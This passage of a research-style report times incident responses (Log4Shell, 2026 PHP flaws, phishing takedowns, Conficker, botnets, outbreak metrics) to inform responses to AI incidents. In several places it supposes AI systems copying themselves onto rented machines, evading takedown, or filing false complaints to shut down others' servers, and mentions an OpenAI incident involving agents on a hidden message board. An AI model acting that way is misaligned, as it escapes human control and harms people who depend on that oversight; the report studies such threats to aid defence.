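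Israel and Britain also credited earlier work. Israel's cyber agency combined scans with data from internet providers and a database of equipment, and said it had closed the flaw quickly by assigning staff to critical infrastructure. Britain's agency had adopted a new system for scoring flaws after an earlier emergency with Microsoft's Exchange email software. It used the scores to decide how much help to give with Log4j, which is close to a playbook with a trigger. The Board reports what officials in both countries told it, but gives no timings to show how much time either arrangement saved.

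The Board was surprised to find less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and it learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But it could not be sure how many attacks there had been, because many organisations did not record them and reporting was mostly voluntary. The apparently limited damage is therefore weak evidence that the response worked.

One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. This work delayed other repairs, and the Board feared that exhausted specialists would leave the profession.

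In July 2022, seven months after disclosure, the Board found that many organisations had still not fully repaired their systems. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. The danger therefore continued after the deadline that the directive set for agencies, and CISA had no authority over the owners of most vulnerable machines.

### China's reporting rule

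The Alibaba engineer reported the flaw to Apache, which could fix it, as security researchers recommend. Chinese rules also require a company to report a flaw in its own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering it. Alibaba's products used Log4j, and the company told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache. If the rule applied, the report was 17 days late. News organisations reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba's work was "worthy of recognition" but did not answer the Board's question about a penalty.

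The Board worried that early reports could let the Chinese government use a flaw before anyone had repaired it, and that punishing Alibaba could discourage other researchers from telling foreign developers first. Another article bans public disclosure during "major national events" without police consent, which could lengthen the period of secrecy. The first worry did not come true here, because the ministry learned of the flaw four days after the public did. The second applies to any rule that makes companies report AI incidents to a government, because such a rule can slow the response if it makes engineers hesitate to call the organisation that can stop the problem.

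### Which response was faster

| Step | SolarWinds | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 to 8 months after the first bad update, by a private firm | A researcher reported the flaw before any known malicious use |
| Attribution | 23 days to suspect Russia, 123 to name the agency | Nobody needed an attacker's name, but organisations had to find Log4j in their own systems |
| Decision | Directive on the day of disclosure | Warning after 1 day, directive after 8 |
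| Action | 7 months until the July deadline for removing intruders | 22 days until agencies' deadline; many organisations elsewhere unfinished after 7 months |

CISA issued its emergency order sooner after disclosure for SolarWinds in 2020, before the JCDC existed, than for Log4Shell in 2021. But in November 2021 CISA had created a list of exploited flaws that agencies must repair, so adding Log4j on 10 December obliged them to fix it without a new directive. If that listing counts as the decision, CISA acted one day after disclosure in 2021 and on the day of disclosure in 2020, so there is still no sign that it became faster.

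Microsoft Exchange is a useful comparison with Log4j because its flaws also became public, but before the JCDC existed. In early March 2021 Microsoft announced that attackers were exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in the software. CISA issued a directive on 3 March, and GAO found that all 23 large civilian agencies reported either installing the fixes or disconnecting the affected servers. The coordination group for that incident first met 13 days after the directive. CISA could therefore already respond to a public flaw within days, using only the power it had before SolarWinds. Unlike Log4j, Exchange was a product its owners knew they had, which probably explains the agencies' results better than any coordinating body does.

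The remaining difference is that SolarWinds involved a hidden intruder, while Log4Shell was a publicly known flaw. Nobody could order agencies to disconnect Orion before anyone knew it was dangerous, and a coordination group or a partnership with companies would have helped only if one of its members had noticed something. Attackers had also been using the Exchange weaknesses since at least January, two months before Microsoft announced them. Decisions came quickly after all three disclosures, but detection was slow in the two cases that involved secret break-ins.

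The new bodies may still have helped with Log4Shell, but the case for them rests on what the participants told the Board and on those 17 early analyses. Too much else changed in the same months for anyone to isolate their effect. CISA announced the JCDC in August, started its list on 3 November and published two playbooks for federal agencies on 16 November, eight days before the engineer's email. Many of the same officials had also just been through two emergencies. SC Magazine described the result as improved "muscle memory", which people can gain without a new organisation.

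### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Five years later CISA faced a similar emergency. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that underlies up to 70% of websites, let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The press called the flaws PHP2Shell. Researchers had found them two years earlier, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities*. The foundation that maintains PHP had not fixed them because nobody knew a practical way to exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif found a way with the help of an AI model.

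Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that decoy servers run by Amazon recorded the first attack attempts on 17 October, before the public knew of the flaws. On 20 October the foundation sent advance notice to the organisations that distribute PHP, and somebody leaked a working attack the same day. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that the leak forced the foundation to publish the fix on 21 October, a day early. Linux distributors already had the fix, so they could pass it on quickly. Advance sharing like this saves time in the action step, but every extra recipient is another possible source of a leak.

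In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, describes thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Most of these probably failed. CrowdStrike said on 23 October that it had seen no successful attack, because each attack has to be adapted to a particular server. Unit 42, a team at the security firm Palo Alto, announced that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government but later withdrew the claim.

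CISA and the National Security Agency issued warnings on 21 October, the day of the fix. They told organisations to install it or take their systems offline, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Some governments and companies closed their sites for a time. CISA said on 21 October that it had seen no exploitation. On 26 October it added the flaws to its list, and MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* gives 29 October as the deadline for civilian agencies.

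| Interval from the flaw's publication | Log4Shell (2021) | PHP2Shell (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's first warning | 1 day | Same day |
| Flaw added to CISA's list | 1 day | 5 days |
| Federal deadline | 22 days, under the emergency directive | 8 days |

The deadline came two weeks sooner than for Log4Shell, but the listing took longer. CISA reserves the list for flaws that attackers are using. Private companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public, but CISA had seen none as of the day of publication. Partnerships like the JCDC exist to pass on such observations. CISA may have had the companies' reports but wanted proof of a successful attack, in which case the delay came from its criteria for listing and not from a lack of communication.

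Outside the government, repairs followed the same pattern as in 2021. They surged for two days, with about 4.3 million services updated each day, then dropped off, according to counts by the internet-scanning firm Censys cited by Cybernews. Nearly a week after disclosure, 11.2 million services ran a repaired version, 32.5 million still appeared vulnerable, and another 60 million did not show their version. The 32.5 million figure is probably too high, since some distributors repair old versions without changing the version number.

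### The coordinating bodies in late 2026

The Review Board is the clearest loss. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Board's, while the Board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Agencies can still review their own conduct, and PPD-41 requires a review after each coordination group. But the National Security Council restricted access to its review of SolarWinds, so GAO could not disclose the contents in full. Outsiders can work out the timing of Log4Shell only because the Board published its account.

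The JCDC was still operating that month, when CISA made it the channel for its voluntary AI playbook. During PHP2Shell, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency each issued their own advice. The advice agreed on the main point, so issuing it separately probably did little harm.

EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports another change, announced in late November 2026. The White House's cyber teams will move under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, with no completion date. CISA has hired more than 200 people for critical posts and expects to add over 400. The extra staff should help when many systems need repair at once. The reorganisation could matter more in an emergency, because PPD-41 makes a named White House official "or an equivalent successor" chair of the Cyber Response Group. Until the White House says who the chair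 is, agencies may lose time finding out.

News reports that month described American plans for a "black" cyberattack, the most severe grade. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of Newsweek's article, identifies the plan as the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 and a draft update that CISA published in December 2024. The plan's scale has six levels, from white, for an unconfirmed or trivial incident, to black, for an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

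The plan assigns lead roles to agencies, much as PPD-41 does. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan* reports that the draft applies from level 2 and that CISA does not regard it as a step-by-step manual. The plan is therefore not a playbook in the sense used here. It might save time in the first hour by settling who is in charge, but people would still have to decide what to disconnect.

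The scale grades an incident by the harm officials expect from it, which lets them act early. A self-copying AI system might be rated green on its first day's damage alone, but an official who knew how fast the copies were multiplying would have reason to rate it much higher.

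## Measured takedown and repair times on the internet

SolarWinds, Log4Shell and PHP2Shell are too few and too different to show how much time any one measure saved. Phishing sites, fake web pages that trick people into entering their passwords, are better evidence because there are thousands of them. Each stays up until somebody persuades a hosting company or registrar to remove it, and researchers at Cambridge have timed the removals.

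### How long phishing sites stay up

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, took reports from PhishTank, where volunteers collect and check suspicious addresses, and had a computer visit each site twice an hour, which dated removals to within about half an hour. If a site failed to answer, the computer kept trying for at least 48 hours, so a short outage did not count as a removal.

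One study timed 1,695 ordinary phishing sites over eight weeks in early 2007. Their mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median was 20. Hosts removed 57% of the sites within a day of the report, but one lasted more than 17 weeks. These figures are rough. Timing began when somebody reported a site, which understates its lifetime, but the study left out sites that had vanished before the first visit, which overstates the average.

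Moore and Clayton think some sites stay up for weeks because several obstacles combine. Somebody has to find the site, the host may not be used to takedown requests, and the bank may not have a working relationship with the local police.

They also estimated the harm caused by delay, using visitor statistics and files of stolen data that a few criminals had left readable. A typical site had about 18 victims if it was taken down within a day, and 8 more for each further day. Only 20 sites had usable daily figures, so these estimates are rough. The harm grows by a roughly constant amount each day, so even a slow takedown is worthwhile. Delay matters much more for a population of copies that doubles every two days.

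The median lifetime of fake pages on five free hosting services ranged from 7 hours at Yahoo to 38 hours at the Russian service by.ru. Some of the gap may be due to the impersonated companies, since most of the fake pages outside Yahoo copied eBay, which may have been slow to request their removal.

Phishing sites began to appear on one of the five, alice.it, in April 2007, and the company removed none of them until early May. After that it acted promptly. Domain names ending in .hk and .cn also lasted much longer in the first month that criminals used them than in later months. A host or registrar that has never handled a certain kind of request may therefore need weeks to learn how, which is a long time in a fast-growing incident. An exercise could in principle teach them this beforehand, though nobody tested that here.

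### Sites the responsible company did not know about

Banks hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed. These firms told Moore and Clayton that they needed only a few hours, yet the average site lasted days. The researchers compared lists of sites from several sources and found that much of the gap arose because many long-lived sites were missing from the list of the company hired to remove them.

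*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) gives figures for an e-commerce company with two well-known brands, covering sites first reported in January 2008.

| Where the fake site was | Mean lifetime if the company knew of it | Mean lifetime if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 hours (240 sites) | 114.7 hours (155 sites) |
| Hijacked machine | 3.5 hours (105 sites) | 103.8 hours (88 sites) |

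The type of host made almost no difference to how long a site stayed up, but sites the company knew about came down more than four days sooner than those it did not. The measured gap is probably somewhat too large, because a site that the company found and removed within minutes still went on its list, while one that disappeared that quickly without its knowledge might have left no record. But sites that stay up longer give the company more time to notice them, which should narrow the gap. Missing records could not easily explain a gap of more than four days.

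A further study looked at two takedown firms' lists of phishing sites. In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary of the study on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, Clayton reports that sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible firm never learned of them, and two days longer when it learned late. Moore told Harvard Magazine that the responsible firm did not know about more than a third of the pages impersonating its client banks, though the other firm often did.

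Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*, estimated how much sharing the lists would have reduced the time fake sites stayed up. Over six months, sites attacking the first firm's banks were up for a total of about 1,005,000 hours. With sharing, the estimated total falls to 418,000 hours, a cut of 58%. For the second firm's banks, the estimated cut is only 22%. The projection assumes that a firm would remove sites reported by a rival as quickly as those it found itself.

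The uneven gain also explains why the firms didn't share. In a comment on the blog post, Eric Olson, a vice president of the takedown firm Cyveillance, argued that firms forced to give away what they had found at great expense would stop investing in the search. He had a commercial interest, but the problem he described is real. Antivirus companies have nevertheless shared samples of suspect code since the early 1990s, and Clayton thought that the banks could force the takedown firms to share too, because the banks were paying them.

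OpenAI and Hugging Face may have lost time the same way the takedown firms did, because they were in touch on 17 July 2026 but did not compare evidence.

Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, found that PhishTank's volunteer votes on whether a site was fake took longer than a company's own check. This gives some support to letting one person decide, although the companies' paid staff may also explain the difference.

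More recent figures come mostly from firms that sell takedowns. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives a median takedown time of 33 minutes and credits direct connections to hosts and contacts agreed beforehand. Standing contacts should save time in this way, but the figure is the company's own, in a piece that promotes its service, and hosts may well be faster now for everybody.

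### Incentives compared with legal power

Moore and Clayton compared how quickly different kinds of illegal content were removed and found that material banned in nearly every country was among the slowest to come down. This suggests that legal power does not determine the speed of removal.

| Content | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Who tried to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites on free hosting, known to the company | 4.3 hours | 0 hours | The impersonated company |
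| Phishing sites on fast-changing networks | 96 hours | 26 hours | Banks and their contractors |
| Fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money safely | 222 hours | 25 hours | Volunteers |
| Sites recruiting people to launder stolen money | 308 hours | 188 hours | Mostly volunteers |
| Child sexual abuse images | 719 hours | 288 hours | Hotlines and police |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-changing networks | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours | Apparently nobody |

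(A median of zero means that more than half of the sites had gone before the researchers' computer could visit them.)

Courts and police were almost never involved in removing phishing sites, and no law set out what a request had to contain. Banks lose money while a fake site is up, so they find its host, wherever it is, and keep asking for the site to be removed. Child sexual abuse images took about a month on average to remove, although most are illegal in every relevant country. The delay seems to come from how the work was divided. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, dealt directly with British hosts and expected them to act within 48 hours. When the host was abroad, it told that country's police and perhaps a partner hotline, then left the removal to them. It told the researchers that contacting foreign hosts would be "treading on other people's toes".

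The comparison between the pharmacies and the phishing sites on fast-changing networks is the most convincing. Both used hijacked machines whose addresses changed every few minutes or hours, yet the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long, and the main remaining difference was whether anyone wanted the sites removed. The comparison with child abuse images is weaker because the researchers did not know how criminals hosted them, and police may leave a site up while they collect evidence.

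The banks succeeded because hosts were willing to help, so a shutdown law could still matter where a host refuses. But a law that sends every request through national police could be slower than phoning the host. Takedowns also depend on who has an incentive to request them. If copies of an AI system rent machines and pay on time, their cloud company loses nothing by leaving them running, and the victims may not know which company to ask.

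Hosts that act quickly also make mistakes. Moore and Clayton describe a 2004 experiment in which Dutch researchers posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it, taking between three hours and three days. A criminal, or an AI system with an email account, could use false complaints in the same way to shut down somebody else's machines.

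### Conficker and the 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm tested cooperation on a larger scale. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released four weeks earlier. Each infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list and needed to register only one of the names to take command of the machines, so defenders, who could also calculate the list, had to block every name on it.

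*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that a small company called Support Intelligence began by registering 500 of the names a day at its own expense. On 3 February 2009, 74 days after the worm appeared, researchers and the FBI met in Atlanta with the operators of domains such as .com and .info and with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The operators agreed to block the names themselves, and ICANN agreed to consider waiving parts of the operators' contracts so that they could continue blocking until 1 April. The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group.

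The author adapted within weeks. A new version, first reported on 20 February, would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 110 top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .com or .uk), most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with over 100 national registries, and ICANN's staff sent each one a list of the names to block. Some refused to act without a court order. As SecurityWeek explained, national registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and often have to follow local law.

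The blocking mostly worked, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the Department of Homeland Security paid for. But before the April deadline, Conficker's author had already moved nearly a million machines to a newer version, which could also pass instructions directly between infected machines. The review relies on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who were judging their own work. Nobody knew what Conficker's author wanted the machines for, so it is also uncertain how much damage the working group prevented.

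The members agreed that they had failed to clean the machines, millions of which were still infected when the review appeared. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, the group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said that "the operation was a complete success, but the patient died". Elektor Magazine's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* reported nearly a million infected machines years later. The group had cut off the worm's author, but the worm could still spread from these machines. Blocking domain names would hinder an AI system much less if it needed no instructions from an author.

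The members' advice was mostly about organisation. They wanted two or three paid staff to keep track of the volunteers' work, earlier contact with internet providers about cleaning infected machines, and an official way to alert the US government, which they had been reaching through personal acquaintances.

In 2009 ICANN turned the improvised waiver into a formal procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request. A registry facing a present or imminent security incident can ask ICANN to excuse it from specific terms of its contract. The request can cover steps already taken, so the registry can block names first and apply afterwards. This is a good model for approval arranged in advance because it removes one reason to hesitate, the concern about breaching the contract. But it covers only registries with the relevant kind of ICANN contract, which leaves out the national registries that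 caused most of the difficulty in 2009. Nobody appears to have measured how much time it saves.

### Deadlines for repairing known flaws

Conficker could spread because owners were slow to install a repair. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, more than two months after its release. CISA began its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021 to shorten this part of the action step. Federal civilian agencies usually have two or three weeks to repair a listed flaw, but the deadlines are optional for companies.

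Estimates of how quickly organisations repair the listed flaws vary widely. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, reported in 2024 a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 for unlisted ones. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the listed flaws once a repair was available. In CISA's 2023 figures, organisations repaired listed flaws an average of only 9 days sooner than unlisted ones, or 36 days sooner where the affected system faced the internet.

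Much of the disagreement comes from whom each study observed. Bitsight scans the internet from outside, so its data include many machines that nobody manages. Firms that pay for tools to track their flaws are likely to be more careful than average, and they repair flaws sooner. The gap in repair times between listed and unlisted flaws also overstates the list's effect, because CISA chooses flaws that attackers are already using. Software makers and the press warn about many of the same flaws, so owners would fix some of them quickly without the list.

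Federal agencies must meet the deadline and other organisations need not, but both face the same flaws, so comparing them helps show the deadline's effect. Bitsight found that agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to repair a listed flaw on time. This suggests that a binding deadline helps but doesn't prove it, because CISA also monitors agencies' networks, and agencies may already have been quicker before the catalogue existed. A study that followed both groups from before November 2021 would give stronger evidence.

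### Botnets that came back

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls. Police and companies have taken down many botnets, with mixed results.

- **Emotet.** Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021. It was active again that November, about ten months later.
- **QakBot.** The FBI took control of it in August 2023 and removed the malicious software from infected machines, of which it had found more than 700,000. Researchers saw new QakBot attacks in December, less than four months later.
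- **TrickBot.** Microsoft said in October 2020 that it had disabled 94% of the botnet's main infrastructure. The botnet survived.
- **Rustock.** Microsoft and American marshals seized its servers in March 2011. The botnet did not recover, and Microsoft counted less than half as many infected machines three months later.
- **Avalanche.** Investigators from 30 countries dismantled this criminal hosting network in late 2016, after a four-year investigation. They seized or blocked more than 800,000 domain names.

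TrickBot's remaining machines helped to rebuild Emotet in 2021, so an incomplete takedown of one botnet undid a more thorough takedown of another. Removing 94% of TrickBot's servers once did not stop it, because its operators could rent new ones within days. This fits the earlier arithmetic on repeated takedowns.

These cases don't show that arresting the operators makes a takedown last. Nobody had arrested Rustock's operators when its servers went offline, and Ukrainian police arrested two people over Emotet, which came back. The list also covers only famous cases, and companies have more reason to advertise a takedown on the day than to report a relapse. For an AI system, there might be no operator to arrest. Avalanche shows that a fast takedown can require long preparation, because investigators planned for four years before they could carry it out almost at once.

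### Round-the-clock contacts and early warnings

The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, has the clearest example of a standing contact between governments. Article 35 requires every member country to name a contact who is available at all hours. The contact can give technical advice, help find suspects and arrange for data to be preserved. Preservation keeps the data available while a formal request for it is processed. In 2014 the treaty's committee found that such requests normally took 6 to 24 months to answer.

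The network therefore protects evidence for attribution more than it speeds up containment. It gives the contacts no power to shut down a machine in another country. The treaty's members do not routinely publish how quickly the contacts answer each other, so their speed is hard to compare with that of the slow formal route.

CISA's warnings to ransomware victims are closer to an emergency service. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment, and attackers often wait hours or days between breaking in and encrypting. Since 2023 the agency has used tips from researchers and companies to call victims before encryption begins, and it sent more than 1,200 warnings in the first year. A warning that arrives in time shortens detection, since the victim would otherwise learn of the break-in from the ransom note. But the number of warnings does not show how many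 arrived in time, how many victims acted on them or how many attacks would have failed anyway. If CISA received more tips than it could handle in a day, it could choose at random whom to call first and compare the results. For now, the clean-up of Mirai is better evidence.

### How strong the evidence is

| Measure | Step shortened | Size of effect | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown firms sharing lists of phishing sites | Detection | About 5 days for sites the responsible firm never learned of, 2 days for sites it learned of late | Moderate: precise timing and a comparison group, but no random assignment |
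| Earlier practice in handling requests | Decision and action | Up to about a month at one host | Weak: one host and two national domains, before and after |
| A party with a strong reason to pursue removal | Detection and action | Phishing sites lasted one-fourteenth as long as pharmacies on similar networks | Moderate: similar technology, different criminals |
| Contacts agreed with hosts in advance | Action | Median takedown of 33 minutes | Weak: a vendor's own figure |
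| Blocking Conficker's domain names in advance | Action | Most names blocked, millions of machines still infected | Weak: one case, judged by participants |
| ICANN's expedited requests | Decision | Not measured | None |
| Binding deadlines for exploited flaws | Action | Agencies 56% more likely to repair on time | Weak to moderate: same flaws, different kinds of organisation, vendor data |
| Botnet takedowns | Action | From under 4 months of relief to lasting removal | Weak: selected cases |
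| The Budapest Convention's contact network | Attribution | Not measured | None |
| CISA's early ransomware warnings | Detection | More than 1,200 warnings in the first year, time saved unknown | Weak: no comparison group |

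## Outbreaks timed from first case to response

Public health, unlike computer security, has had a common standard for timing a response since 2021, when researchers proposed the 7-1-7 target. The target is to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete an early response within 7 days of notification. Officials have since applied it to well over a thousand outbreaks and suspected cases. Their figures show which steps take the most time, and in a few countries prepared responses can be compared with unprepared ones.

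*Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times* modelled vaccination campaigns that begin within 15 days of an outbreak's start. In the model, these campaigns cut cases and deaths by about 80% for cholera, and by up to 55% for measles where few people are already vaccinated. Real campaigns usually take months to begin, so there are few fast ones to check these estimates against.

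### How officials date an outbreak

For a disease new to an area, timing starts on the day the first linked patient fell ill. For one that is always present, it starts when cases rise past a level set in advance. Detection is the day any source first recorded the event, and notification is the day it was first reported to an authority responsible for acting on it. The response is complete when officials have taken seven actions: send investigators, assess the spread and the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin safe treatment, begin measures in affected communities, inform the public, and set up coordination. Most of these actions count once they have begun, so officials can meet all three targets while the outbreak is still growing.

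Officials usually reconstruct the dates afterwards from case reports and responders' memories. A thorough investigation may find an earlier patient, which makes detection look slower, just as Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts did. Missing records can make a response look shorter than it was. For example, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) used the latest available date when one of the seven response dates was missing.

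These definitions fit the OpenAI incident quite well. The 14 days before a team noticed the agents' message board count as detection. The 32 or so days before an alert reached the duty staff count as notification, for which the target is one day. The second delay therefore belongs to the handover between the people who saw the problem and the people who could act, though it could otherwise be mistaken for a delay in detection or decision.

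### Where the time goes

Bochner and colleagues reviewed 41 serious events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* (Nakiire, Bochner and colleagues, 2025) covered 42 events in Uganda. The 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, pooled 148 outbreaks from 18 countries in *From 18 countries to yours* (2025). The largest study, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026), assessed 1,435 events in Thailand. Some Ugandan events may appear in more than one of the first three rows of the table.

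| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Nakiire and colleagues, Uganda | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |
| 7-1-7 Alliance, 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

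Outside Thailand, countries missed the response target more often than any other target. In 80% of the events that Bochner and colleagues studied, officials took a first action within a day of notification, but they needed a median of 8 days to complete all seven response actions. Responders most often blamed a lack of immediately available money or other resources, followed by slow laboratory confirmation and a shortage of medicines, vaccines and protective equipment.

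Detection took a median of 6 days, but the slowest took 157. The most common reason for delay was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Officials completed the response to haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa in a median of 3 days, but took a median of 31 days for diseases with a routine vaccine, such as measles. The people, laboratories and rules were mostly the same, so the gap probably reflects how frightening each disease is and how large a campaign it requires.

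Two-thirds of Thailand's events involved a single patient, which makes a response easier to complete. The 50% figure also covers only the 58% of events with complete dates. If none of the others met the target, the share would be 29%, close to the results of the other studies.

Thai law requires officials to report 13 dangerous diseases within 3 hours and investigate them within 12. Officials reported 90% of events involving dangerous and emerging diseases on time and completed 99% of responses on time, compared with 60% and 82% for respiratory infections. Yet they detected only 71% of the dangerous and emerging disease events on time, the lowest share for any disease group. The deadlines don't fully explain the fast responses, because some of these events were suspected cases that later tested negative and needed little further work. But the pattern is what one would expect of a legal deadline,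 which can speed up the response to a known case but doesn't help anyone detect one.

Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, broke the middle of the process into smaller steps for 83 African outbreaks in 2024. Health workers collected samples within two days in 95% of cases, but laboratories reported results within a day of receiving them in only 48%. Poliovirus results took a median of 35 days. Only 40% of outbreaks met the study's detection target, which required the first patient to reach a clinic in under three days and is stricter than the 7-1-7 target.

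### Whether countries have become faster

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, requires countries to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Chan, Brewer and Madoff (2010) found in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* that the median time between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. Most of that period came before the revision took effect, so the revision can't be the main cause of the fall. Email, mobile phones and online news spread in the same years.

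*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 selected outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in the years after the regulations. Detection became faster and outbreaks ended sooner, but notification became slower. The regression adjusted for other differences between outbreaks, which guards against comparing an easy year with a hard one. The study did not establish what caused the changes, though the paper lists a new WHO emergencies programme and donor support as possible reasons. Only 184 of the 296 outbreaks had usable detection dates.

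The series is difficult to extend to 2024 because Moussana and colleagues end the detection interval when a patient reaches a clinic, while under 7-1-7 it ends when somebody records the event. One outbreak's interval may therefore be shorter than another's under one definition and longer under the other.

Better record-keeping can also make responses look faster. In South Sudan, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, complete dates existed for only two of the nine outbreaks that officials could assess from before they adopted the target, and for seven of nine afterwards. Comparing average times across the two periods would mostly mean comparing well-documented outbreaks with the few earlier ones that had complete dates. Some claims of progress compare different diseases in different places. *Preparedness of the Ghana Health Service for field epidemiology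 and applied biostatistics* reports a fall in response time from 14 days to 3, but the 14 days are for cholera in one region and the 3 are for meningitis in another, both in 2016.

There is evidence that detection became faster up to 2009, and in Africa for a few years before the COVID-19 pandemic. This evidence does not show that the regulations caused either improvement, and there is no sign that notification has become quicker in recent years.

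### Nigeria's outbreak fund and its polio centre

In 2016, according to *Establishing event-based surveillance system in Nigeria*, no Nigerian state reported having emergency outbreak funds that it could access within 24 hours. Nigeria later created a revolving fund for early investigations. Bochner and colleagues cite a study by Dada, Lee and colleagues (2022), which found that the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2 once the fund existed.

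This fund resembles a standing authority because somebody has already approved the spending. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other improvements in Nigeria's health service over the same period contributed to the result, but it still fits the main obstacle that responders named in the five-country study. In Thailand, however, only 3 of the 297 obstacles to response concerned funding, so the same fund would probably save very little time there.

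In Nigeria, a traveller with Ebola collapsed at Lagos airport on 20 July 2014, and the government opened an incident centre on 23 July. The centre's structure and many of its staff, including its manager, came from the emergency operations centre that Nigeria had been running against polio since 2012. Staff followed up nearly 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended after three months with 20 cases.

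Nobody has measured how many days the polio centre saved. Guinea is the usual comparison, but a poor one. Ebola spread there for about three months before WHO heard of it in March 2014, according to *The geography of waiting*, and a command centre could not have prevented that failure of detection. Senegal is a fairer comparison. It had no polio centre like Nigeria's, yet nobody else caught the disease from its imported case in August 2014. Accounts of Nigeria's response also differ. When the government set up a new Ebola task force in June 2026, the president's chief of staff recalled that last time "everyone was scrambling to respond", according to ETV Bharat's *Nigeria Records First Ebola case In Abuja* (2026).

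That task force had four months to prepare before the next case arrived. A woman fell ill on 7 October, went to a private clinic on 11 October and was diagnosed on 20 October (Tribune, *Nigeria reports first imported Ebola Bundibugyo case in Abuja*, 2026). Doctors first suspected malaria. The virologist Oyewale Tomori told the newspaper Leadership that better questions about her travels might have revealed the disease sooner (*Nigeria's Ebola Case*, carried by allAfrica, 2026). All 62 of her contacts finished quarantine by 13 November. In 2014 doctors suspected Ebola within about two days, yet 19 other people caught it. The 2026 case was detected more slowly but led to no known spread, so the size of an outbreak is a poor guide to the speed of the response.

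### Uganda's repeated Ebola outbreaks

Uganda has had enough Ebola outbreaks to compare one with another. Mohammed Lamorde, of the country's Infectious Diseases Institute, set out the dates of the 2022 outbreak in a 2023 presentation. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a May 2026 outbreak of the rarer Bundibugyo species.

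| Interval | 2022, rural Mubende | 2026, Kampala |
|---|---|---|
| Start to detection | 43 days | 6 days |
| Detection to notification | under 1 day | under 1 day |
| Notification to completed early response | 9 days | 2 days |

(Lamorde's slide gives 46 days for detection in 2022, but the dates on it are 43 days apart.)

Part of the apparent gain in detection comes from the choice of starting date. In 2026 the ministry counted from 8 May, when the first known patient crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The probable first patient in Congo had fallen ill on 24 April, 20 days before Uganda detected the disease. The later date is reasonable for judging Uganda's doctors, who could not have found a patient still in Congo, but in 2022 the virus had been spreading inside Uganda from the start.

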